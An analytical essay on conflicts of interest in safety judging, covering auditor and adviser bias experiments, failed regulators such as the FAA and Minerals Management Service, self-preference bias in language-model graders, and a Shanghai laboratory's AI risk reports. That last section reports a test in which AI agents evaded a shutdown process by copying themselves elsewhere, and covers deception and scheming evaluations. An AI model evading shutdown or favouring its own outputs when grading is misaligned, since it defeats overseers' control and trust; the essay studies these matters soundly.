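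In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large American accounting firm read five invented cases in which a company proposed a debatable way of keeping its accounts. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21%. The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and the auditors had nothing else at stake. They also had reason to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Moore and colleagues also tried a plausible safeguard, having some auditors work out their own figure before they saw the company's, but it made no detectable difference.

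The second experiment put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents each wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and were paid $3 if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. The agents had nothing to gain at that point by favouring their clients, but the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, although their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

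Some agents had received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some only the prospect of further business from the client. The form of payment did not significantly change their private valuations. In the third experiment, every agent got the same flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The gap between the two sides persisted, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness had no significant effect. But each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, too few to rule out an effect of money or friendship. The results therefore do not show that it is harmless for testers to hold shares in the company whose AI they test.

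These results complicate the case for paying testers a fixed salary, which removes a reason to bias the result but doesn't stop the tester from favoring one side. A safety researcher who defends this year's model to journalists and then assesses next year's is in much the same position as the agents. Asking her in confidence may not help, because the agents' confidential answers were biased too. Her confidence in her own answer may not be a reliable guide either. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

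The agents were amateurs who had known about the company for a few minutes, and valuing a company leaves more room for opinion than scoring a test with a right answer. The bias should therefore matter most in the parts of a safety evaluation that depend on interpretation, such as deciding whether an odd result is a warning sign or a bug.

### Models that grade models

Researchers now use language models for much of the grading when they evaluate other language models. If a developer uses its own model as the grader, that grader has no salary or shares at stake, but it still may not be impartial.

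Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as graders on tasks where a program could establish the right grade. They counted how often each grader passed answers that had failed a requirement. They divided the grader's rate of wrong passes for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

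On a set of programming problems with 5,685 tests, the ratio was about 20 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6 for the company's smaller gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for the largest of Google's Gemma models in the study. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because the model graded 97% of the tests correctly and so made few mistakes of any kind. On a second set, with simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly distinguishable from 1.

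A ratio above 1 may arise because a model that misread a problem when writing the code misreads it again when grading the code, rather than because it favors its own work. The cause hardly matters for a safety verdict, since the fault gets through either way. In the worked example, a second judge likewise added little if it missed the same faults as the first.

Pombal and colleagues also used a medical benchmark with 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria. A program can't check most of these criteria, so they compared each grader with a majority vote of five models from different families. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than the panel did. Two Llama models from Meta graded themselves more harshly than they graded others. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than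 on criteria about accuracy. This is discouraging because emergency referrals are the closest the benchmark comes to a safety question. A majority vote of five graders reduced the bias on the simple instructions but did not remove it.

A developer might instead use a different model from its own range to judge a model's answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested that arrangement with four families of freely available models and 9,312 comparisons, in which no model graded its own answers. Graders still gave answers from their own family more support than other graders gave the same answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing graders on the same answers was essential, because a cruder measure, which compared a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, made the Qwen grader look heavily biased and the Yi grader almost neutral,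 mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Part of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

Results vary more in other experiments. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favored their own model families, but found no such bias in Llama or Mistral graders. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports shifts of +3.8% and +2.6% for two families and −2.8% for a third. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some graders marked their own answers down. A reader therefore can't apply a standard correction to a developer's self-graded scores. Someone has to measure the bias for each model and task, and developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies.

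Almost none of this work concerns dangerous abilities. The closest paper, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), found that models often rated a risky action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done.

### Disclosing the conflict

If a stake can't be removed, the usual fallback is to disclose it and let readers make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make things worse. Cain gives the full results of their experiment in his doctoral dissertation.

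In the experiment, 147 students played six rounds, each with a different jar of coins. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined a jar closely and suggested its value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then made their own guess. They earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only half of the estimators they advised knew this.

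| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

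Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may have raised their figures because they expected estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4.

The evidence about advisers is stronger than the evidence about the people they advised. As Cain acknowledges, the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident, and discounting it made estimates less accurate. The loss in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

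*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) followed this up with further experiments. Sah repeated the main one, about house prices, in *Understanding the (Perverse) Effects of Disclosing Conflicts of Interest* (2019). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Both studies found that disclosure had little or no effect on how recipients used the advice, but their combined results suggest that it left recipients financially worse off.

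Disclosure does not always have this effect on advisers. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosure reduced bias where people understood the norm to be "clients first" and increased it where they understood the norm to be self-interest. In *Disclosing advisor’s interests neither helps nor hurts*, a Dutch project, deception was equally common with and without disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure does best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious.

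It is hard to say which of these situations an AI company's safety team is in. Many of its members probably took the job because they worry about AI, which might make "clients first" the stronger norm, but launch deadlines work against it. A system card also differs from coin-jar advice because the company will publish another card in a few months and may care about its reputation. Still, if the card disclosed that the testers work for the developer, readers would learn only the direction of a possible bias, and they would need to know its size to correct for it. Coin-jar estimators who knew that their advisers gained from high guesses still did not discount the advice enough.

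### Whether people believe the judge

Surveys measure what people believe about a judge, which may have little to do with whether the judge is right. Before the trial in Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and their belief was correct. The board reviewed most reports only as a formality. The system had still run for more than a decade, which shows that people can go on commissioning, writing and filing safety reports that none of them believes.

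The wording of a survey matters because people often distrust a profession but trust the member of it they know. Cain cites 1998 research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. If AI users are similar, polls about "AI companies" will show more distrust than polls about the company whose chatbot respondents use every day. Asking who should test AI instead measures which arrangement people prefer. "Independent experts" is an attractive answer partly because both words sound good. Someone who picks it might still consider an auditor independent if the developer chose and paid them.

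Admitting bad news can also make people more credible. Cain describes a study in which managers who warned of poor earnings seemed more credible afterwards, at least for a while. Readers may likewise trust a company more when its system card reports an embarrassing failure, and they usually should, since the company has little reason to invent one. But a company could also admit small faults so that readers are less likely to suspect it of hiding larger ones.

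Experts do not necessarily adjust for a stake in the result any better than the public does. John et al. (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomized trial at a medical journal that showed some reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. The declarations had no effect on any of the reviewers' quality ratings. The reviewers may have been right to judge the manuscripts on their contents, which they could read in full. Readers of a system card have less evidence to judge by, because they usually see a summary of the tests and can't rerun them.

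Even an explicit warning may not stop people from being swayed by a biased source. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. More accurate answers improved a student's chance of winning $100. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

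## Other industries that joined promotion and safety in one body

In older industries, several governments have asked one agency both to promote a dangerous technology and to judge its safety. These cases offer a longer record than the experiments on paid judges, which last an afternoon, or the trial in Gujarat, which lasted two years. People who want outside checks on AI developers often cite such precedents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the experience of other industries justifies scepticism about companies "checking their own homework".

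### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging and regulating nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over regulation. Its *History* describes the aim of the AEC's regulation as protecting the public without requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. The AEC also owned laboratories that designed reactors and studied how they might fail, so it resembled a state-run AI laboratory more closely than the other agencies in this section do.

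The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first tried to separate promotion from regulation internally. In 1961 it put them under different officials, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs to different sites. Both still answered to the same commissioners, and through the 1960s more and more critics called the rules too lax. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's assumptions about emergency cooling. In 1973 the commission asked for a legal separation. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the two successor organizations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate development agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, opened the following January.

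In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but it was assessing itself. An outside commission had been more critical after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, four years after the split. Congress had moved existing regulators into the new agency, and the presidential commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. The commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

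### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty both to promote its industry and to keep it safe. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner brought it down in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, later found that one cause was the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The board had recommended both after a fire in 1988. In October 1996, before the board issued its report on the crash, Congress passed a law with a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate", which made safety the agency's highest priority.

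The conflict of interest returned through delegation. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose these representatives itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, whose new software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

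In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure. The FAA also made mistakes of its own. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

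This time Congress left the delegation in place but tightened it. A December 2020 law gave the FAA authority to approve individual representatives and set penalties for managers who interfered with them. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still punish a representative through pay or the order of furloughs. An AI company's internal safety team faces the same pressures, usually without a regulator that approves its members.

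From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a scheduled American airliner killed more than one person, and the FAA delegated heavily throughout those years. People who cite the 737 MAX against delegation seldom mention this record. It owes much to better engines, training and data, so it doesn't prove that delegation is harmless.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan founded its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001 and placed it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency regulated private utilities, including Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power, and three reactors melted down.

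The Japanese parliament appointed its own commission of inquiry, which in July 2012 called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission found that TEPCO and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut all power to the plant. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but it did not order any. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, but a new rule restricted their return to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

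The new authority has shown that it can refuse a restart. In November 2024 it rejected an application for a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first rejection under the post-Fukushima rules. Its overall safety record is harder to interpret. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) pointed out that fewer than 5% of the country's remaining reactors were running a year after the accident, and that idle reactors are easier to keep safe. Utilities have since restarted only some of the reactors.

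### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982, the US Minerals Management Service sold oil companies the right to drill offshore, collected royalties on what they produced and regulated the safety of their rigs. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) puts the spill at about 4.9 million barrels. The presidential commission that investigated blamed the conflict between revenue and safety, and also found that the agency lacked the money and the petroleum engineers to do its job.

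Reporters and investigators found plenty of evidence to support the charge of capture. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device meant to stop blowouts might fail in deep water, but the agency had required no changes. The newspaper also cited two reports in which the Interior Department's inspector general said employees had accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from oil companies. The sex and drugs involved an office that sold oil the government had received as royalties and had no part in rig safety.

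Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, went hunting, fishing and golfing with people from the oil industry until about 2007. One employee told the inspector general that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns, a background that a reorganization in Washington doesn't change.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up within about a month of the explosion. A revenue office separated in October 2010, and a leasing bureau and a safety bureau followed in October 2011. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's later restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

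No comparable spill has happened since, but none happened in the agency's first 28 years either, and Carrigan notes that offshore spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year. If disasters of this size happen about once in 28 years, the new bureaus had nearly a 60% chance of avoiding one in their first fifteen years, even if the break-up changed nothing.

### Why disasters make a poor sample

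All four agencies attracted inquiries because something had gone wrong or many people feared it would. Suppose a country has 50 agencies that combine promotion with safety and 50 that only regulate, and five of each preside over a disaster. Combining the roles makes no difference to the risk of disaster. But investigators of the first five will find a conflict of interest, because there is one, and will probably blame it. Investigators of the other five will blame tight budgets or poor communication. Nobody will investigate the 45 combined agencies that had no disaster, so a reader of the reports will wrongly conclude that combining the roles is dangerous.

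Carrigan connects this to a finding in psychology that people overestimate how common something is when the examples are memorable. Politicians have another reason to favour the explanation, because they can reorganize an agency within months and be seen to have acted.

The histories are still good evidence for a narrower claim, that judges sometimes know of a danger and stay silent. A document recording one such case shows that this happens, however investigators chose the case. It can't show how often judges stay silent, or whether an independent judge would have spoken. Estimating that requires verdicts on many products, including unremarkable ones.

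### Drug trials and bond ratings

Medicine has the largest collection of such verdicts. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would be.

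This ratio reflects other causes as well as bias. A company may pay for large trials only when it already expects the product to succeed, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. It may also compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference with standard checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A company could therefore run a technically sound trial but choose a question that favours its product. An AI developer's evaluations could likewise pass a methodological review and still be one-sided if the developer chose which dangers to test for and how hard to look.

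The review also found a gap that even a company that tested only good products would have no honest reason for. In six papers that compared studies' written conclusions with their own results, the two agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others (interval 0.70 to 0.98). If 90 in 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their data, about 75 in 100 sponsored studies would. Six papers are not many, and the upper end of the interval is close to 1, but the result gives readers of a system card some reason to trust its numbers more than its summary. The review is less informative about the size of the exaggeration. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that nineteen papers compared the size of reported benefits, but their data differed too much for the reviewers to combine.

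Credit ratings come closer to an experiment, because two agencies that rated the same bonds changed who paid them at different times. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the grades. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

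Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond rules out the explanation that companies had become safer. A general change of policy at S&P in 1974 is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised all of S&P's ratings. Jiang and colleagues found increases only where the conflict of interest was greater, among bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality. An AI evaluator that depends on developers' fees might be equally selective, and a reader who checked only its work on small customers or obviously harmless models would find nothing wrong.

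S&P's higher ratings could have been more accurate than its earlier ones. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, offers some evidence against explaining such differences this way. Firms that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than similar firms but defaulted just as often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings justified.

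Having investors pay for credit ratings doesn't necessarily make the ratings neutral either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings shifted with their investor clients' positions. The shift was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An investor who already owns a bond wants it rated highly, just as a government that has adopted an AI model may want to hear that it is safe.

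### Agencies that did not fail

Trials and ratings show how a stake in the outcome affects a verdict, but not what happens inside a public body that regulates an industry and also does something else for it. To study that, Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies, most of which had never presided over a famous disaster. His thesis became a book in 2017.

Carrigan based his measure on grades given to federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office worked with agencies to grade nearly all of these programmes. Carrigan used only the part of each grade that recorded whether a programme had met its goals, then averaged these scores across each agency's programmes, giving larger ones more weight.

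| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major task | 38 | 47.9 |

The combined agencies scored nine points below all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and accounted for their funding. The critics of combined agencies are right to that extent.

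But Carrigan found no sign that regulation suffers while the other task thrives, as their usual explanation implies. Combined agencies averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. Their staff were slightly less likely to agree strongly that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (29%, against 32% elsewhere), but this confusion explained only part of the gap. In the book, Carrigan suggests that these agencies often keep conflicting goals apart with internal barriers, which then stop people from sharing what they know.

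The scores also have weaknesses. A Cato Institute review of the book points out that the executive branch was rating its own agencies, so the scores are themselves a form of self-evaluation. Cato is a libertarian think tank. The graders may also have had political favourites. A conservative shift about as large as the difference between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with 11 more points from Bush's budget office, which is more than the effect of combining tasks. Carrigan adjusted for agencies' politics, but the graders may have had other biases that he couldn't measure. An agency could also score well by meeting modest goals, and a score for meeting goals is a poor measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe.

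The comparison is also broader than the question about AI, because Carrigan counted an agency as combined if it had any major task besides regulation, and many such tasks have nothing to do with promoting an industry. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) narrowed the comparison and found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. CAISI is in that position, since it has to assist the American AI industry as well as test its models.

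### The costs of separation

Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service and found that the usual account of its failure gets the history partly backwards. Before 1982, two older agencies split the work. One, the US Geological Survey, collected royalties so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The House Appropriations Committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" and welcomed the merger. In 2010, the Interior Department separated functions it had joined for good reasons in 1982.

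Carrigan doubts critics' claim that collecting revenue made the agency reluctant to restrain drilling, because its revenue and offshore staff hardly worked together. In September 2008, 69% of the agency's engineers and inspectors were in Louisiana and only 5% were in Colorado, where 74% of its business staff worked. If the agency had put revenue first, its revenue side should at least have functioned well, but Congress criticized that side for 25 years, while the offshore side won awards.

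The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), a white paper by critics of the agency, raised another objection, that the agency could pay part of its costs with money from the leases. Carrigan replies that this money came from rents on leases that were not yet producing, and that Congress fixed the amount in advance. A regulator that wanted to protect this income would have approved fewer wells.

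His defence is weaker on leasing. The people who leased the seabed worked closely with those who regulated the rigs, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict. He argues that politics settled the conflict, since presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more drilling. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on a Middlebury College site, similarly argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. If that is right, the break-up removed a conflict between two offices but left the political pressure in place, because both new bureaus still answer to the Secretary of the Interior.

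Separation also had a drawback. Even inside the old agency, poor communication between its two halves caused errors. The GAO found in 2008 that when companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections to the people who checked royalties. Leasing and safety shared so much work that separating them took until October 2011, and the department said in its own plan that the two bureaus would still have to coordinate closely. In AI, the equivalent problem would be that the people training a model no longer tell its testers when they change something important.

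A new legal structure doesn't determine how an agency behaves. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a research review, concludes that formal independence often differs from independence in practice. The difference depends partly on how often staff move to and from more political agencies, and on how many politicians or groups must agree to a policy change. The distance between offices and the mix of professions among the staff can also reinforce or undermine a decision to combine or separate tasks. The review also reports that agencies run by career officials tend to perform better than those run by political appointees, who follow their political superiors more closely. These findings suggest that moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House would matter more than another change of name.

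Carrigan's thesis ends with a mathematical model of when a politician should give two tasks to one agency. The agency in the model tries to do what the politician wants, but it isn't sure how she ranks the two goals. An agency with both tasks can move people between them when circumstances change, but it may misread her priorities and move them the wrong way. When outside events tend to help both goals or hurt both, a misreading does little damage. When events help one goal and hurt the other, it is usually better to keep the tasks apart. Deep-water drilling helped one and hurt the other, because it brought in record lease sales and made the regulator's work much harder. A sudden jump in an AI model's abilities would probably do the same, since it makes the model easier to sell and its dangers harder to test.

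## What state laboratories publish about AI risk

Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory both builds a technology and studies its dangers. In July 2025 it published two long papers, one assessing the dangers of other developers' models and the other presenting a model of its own and reporting how safe it is. Readers can therefore compare how the laboratory judges its rivals' models with how it judges its own.

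### Verdicts on other people's models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of 18 models in seven areas of risk. The researchers sorted the models using a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. In this framework, a red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. To draw the lines, the researchers consider where a model would run, who or what might cause the harm, and what abilities that would require.

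A model in the green zone has crossed neither line, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A model in the red zone warrants "suspension of development and/or deployment" until the developer has adequately reduced the risk.

| Area of risk | Verdict, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | All models green |
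| AI research outside human control | All models green |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Copying itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

No model reached the red zone, but the report warned that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyberattack, persuasion and collusion. Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, so the criticism was not only of foreign models.

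The 18 models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none came from the laboratory itself. The researchers said they wanted a mix of sizes, open and proprietary models, successive versions, and models with and without special training in reasoning. These criteria did not exclude the laboratory's own models. The smallest model tested had 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the laboratory had released an 8-billion-parameter language model, InternLM3, in January 2025.

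The laboratory may have left out its own models for innocent reasons. Far more people use the companies' models, so testing those is more useful, and a laboratory that rated its own models green in a comparison with competitors' would invite suspicion. But the omission means outsiders have no zone rating for any model the laboratory built.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated the tests in February 2026. It lists 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and eight from Chinese companies. Again, none is the laboratory's own, although its science model Intern-S1 had been public since July 2025 and the cut-off for inclusion was January 31, 2026. In April 2026 the laboratory's page for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* still listed version 1.5 as current.

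The new version is in some ways less definite than the old one. Its summary table describes each test but no longer gives the zones, and the paper concludes more loosely that current risks are "manageable". It updates five of the seven areas but not biological and chemical risk, even though that was where the laboratory was least sure of its answer in 2025 and called for more detailed study.

Liu and colleagues made several tests harder. They added 17 cyberattack scenarios, in which current models had limited success. On deception, they found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5% of its extra training data was bad.

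In a new test of self-replication, an AI agent had to keep a service running while an outside process kept shutting down its copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a fresh copy beyond the reach of the shutdown in 70% of runs. Most models kept adding copies where they were being deleted. It is debatable how much of this is danger and how much is competence, since the agent's job was to keep the service running. The update describes the escape both as a risk and as the step that weaker models failed to take. The results it discusses are for models from the 2025 list, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5, so it provides less information about self-replication in the models of 2026.

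### The laboratory's verdict on its own model

The second paper of July 2025, *SafeWork-R1* (2025), presents a model that reasons about text and images. The laboratory built it by giving Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B further training meant to raise safety and ability together. The laboratory's main result is an average gain of 46.54% over the Alibaba model on safety benchmarks, and it ranks its model above GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

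Six benchmarks provide the main evidence. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. The four competing models are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Who made it | SafeWork-R1 | Alibaba base model | Best of four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | The laboratory, East China Normal University and others | 92.0 | 70.4 | 82.1 |
| FLAMES | The laboratory and Fudan University | 65.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
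| MSSBench | University of California (Santa Cruz and Berkeley) | 74.8 | 53.8 | 70.5 |
| XSTest | European and American researchers | 99.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| SIUO | Fudan University and others | 90.5 | 38.2 | 92.9 |
| M³oralBench (mean of three parts) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 64.5 | 60.7 | 74.3 |

SafeWork-R1 beats the best rival by about 10 and 27 points on the two benchmarks that the laboratory's researchers helped make. It leads on one of the other four benchmarks, by about 4 points, and trails on the remaining three. All four rivals do better on M³oralBench, which tests moral judgment about pictures.

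Six benchmarks are too few to prove favouritism, and the pattern could arise without it. Researchers who believe that certain failures matter will write a test for those failures and later train a model to avoid them, so the model will do well on their test. FLAMES consists of Chinese-language questions designed to lure a model into harmful answers, a danger that a Shanghai laboratory could reasonably care about more than a Californian company does. A reader can't infer from the score how the model would handle failures that the laboratory never thought of.

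On FLAMES, a scoring model that comes with the benchmark decides which answers are harmless. The laboratory helped to make both the benchmark and the scoring model, and it also built the model being tested. On XSTest, which checks whether a model will answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. SafeWork-R1's score of 99.2% is easier to believe because another company's model did the grading.

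The overlap extends to training. The researchers trained a smaller model, the Safety Verifier, to recognise unsafe answers, and used models of this kind to guide SafeWork-R1's training. They organised the Verifier's training examples into 10 categories of risk and 400 subcategories, "ensuring consistency between the generated data and evaluation benchmarks". The Verifier therefore learned from examples of the kinds of risk the benchmarks test. This is common practice and need not involve any leaked test questions, but it makes a high score weaker evidence about dangers the benchmarks don't cover.

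The researchers report the Verifier's accuracy on four public benchmarks. It was the most accurate of ten models on two of them, by less than a percentage point each time. It led by about 8 points on the laboratory's private test set. On SIUO, eight of the nine other models were more accurate. To their credit, the researchers published that result alongside the favorable ones.

In one experiment, the laboratory measured safety without any outside involvement. The researchers added a set of models that steer SafeWork-R1 toward safety as it writes each answer. Its safety score then rose from 77.1 to 93.8 on 1,000 prompts the laboratory had collected, according to a verifier the laboratory had trained. The improvement may well be real, but the researchers offer no second measure of safety. For factual knowledge, they also marked the answers with a fixed rule, and by that measure accuracy rose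 from 49.2% to 54.3%.

The 46.54% figure also needs care. On the four benchmarks that the paper groups under safety, the average score rose from 63.4 to 89.2, a gain of 25.8 points or about 41%. Averaging the percentage gains on each of the six benchmarks instead gives about 48%, so the headline figure was probably calculated in a similar way. Nearly half of it would then come from SIUO, which tests whether a model notices danger when a picture and a question are each harmless but the combination is not. The base model did so badly on SIUO that its score more than doubled. Without SIUO, the average gain would be about 30%, which is still substantial but smaller than a reader would infer from the summary alone.

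The results on values also seem to contain an error. The averages printed for the four rivals are correct only if each rival's FLAMES score is paired with the M³oralBench scores on the next rival's row, so one set of scores has probably shifted by one row. SafeWork-R1's rank is the same either way. Readers can find the error only because the laboratory published the individual scores as well as the averages.

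The larger problem is that the two July papers measure different things. The benchmarks for SafeWork-R1 mostly test whether a model refuses or gives a warning in response to a request, and whether it helps when it should. The risk report measures what a model could do, such as break into a server or correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model can be polite and cautious in conversation and still have dangerous abilities.

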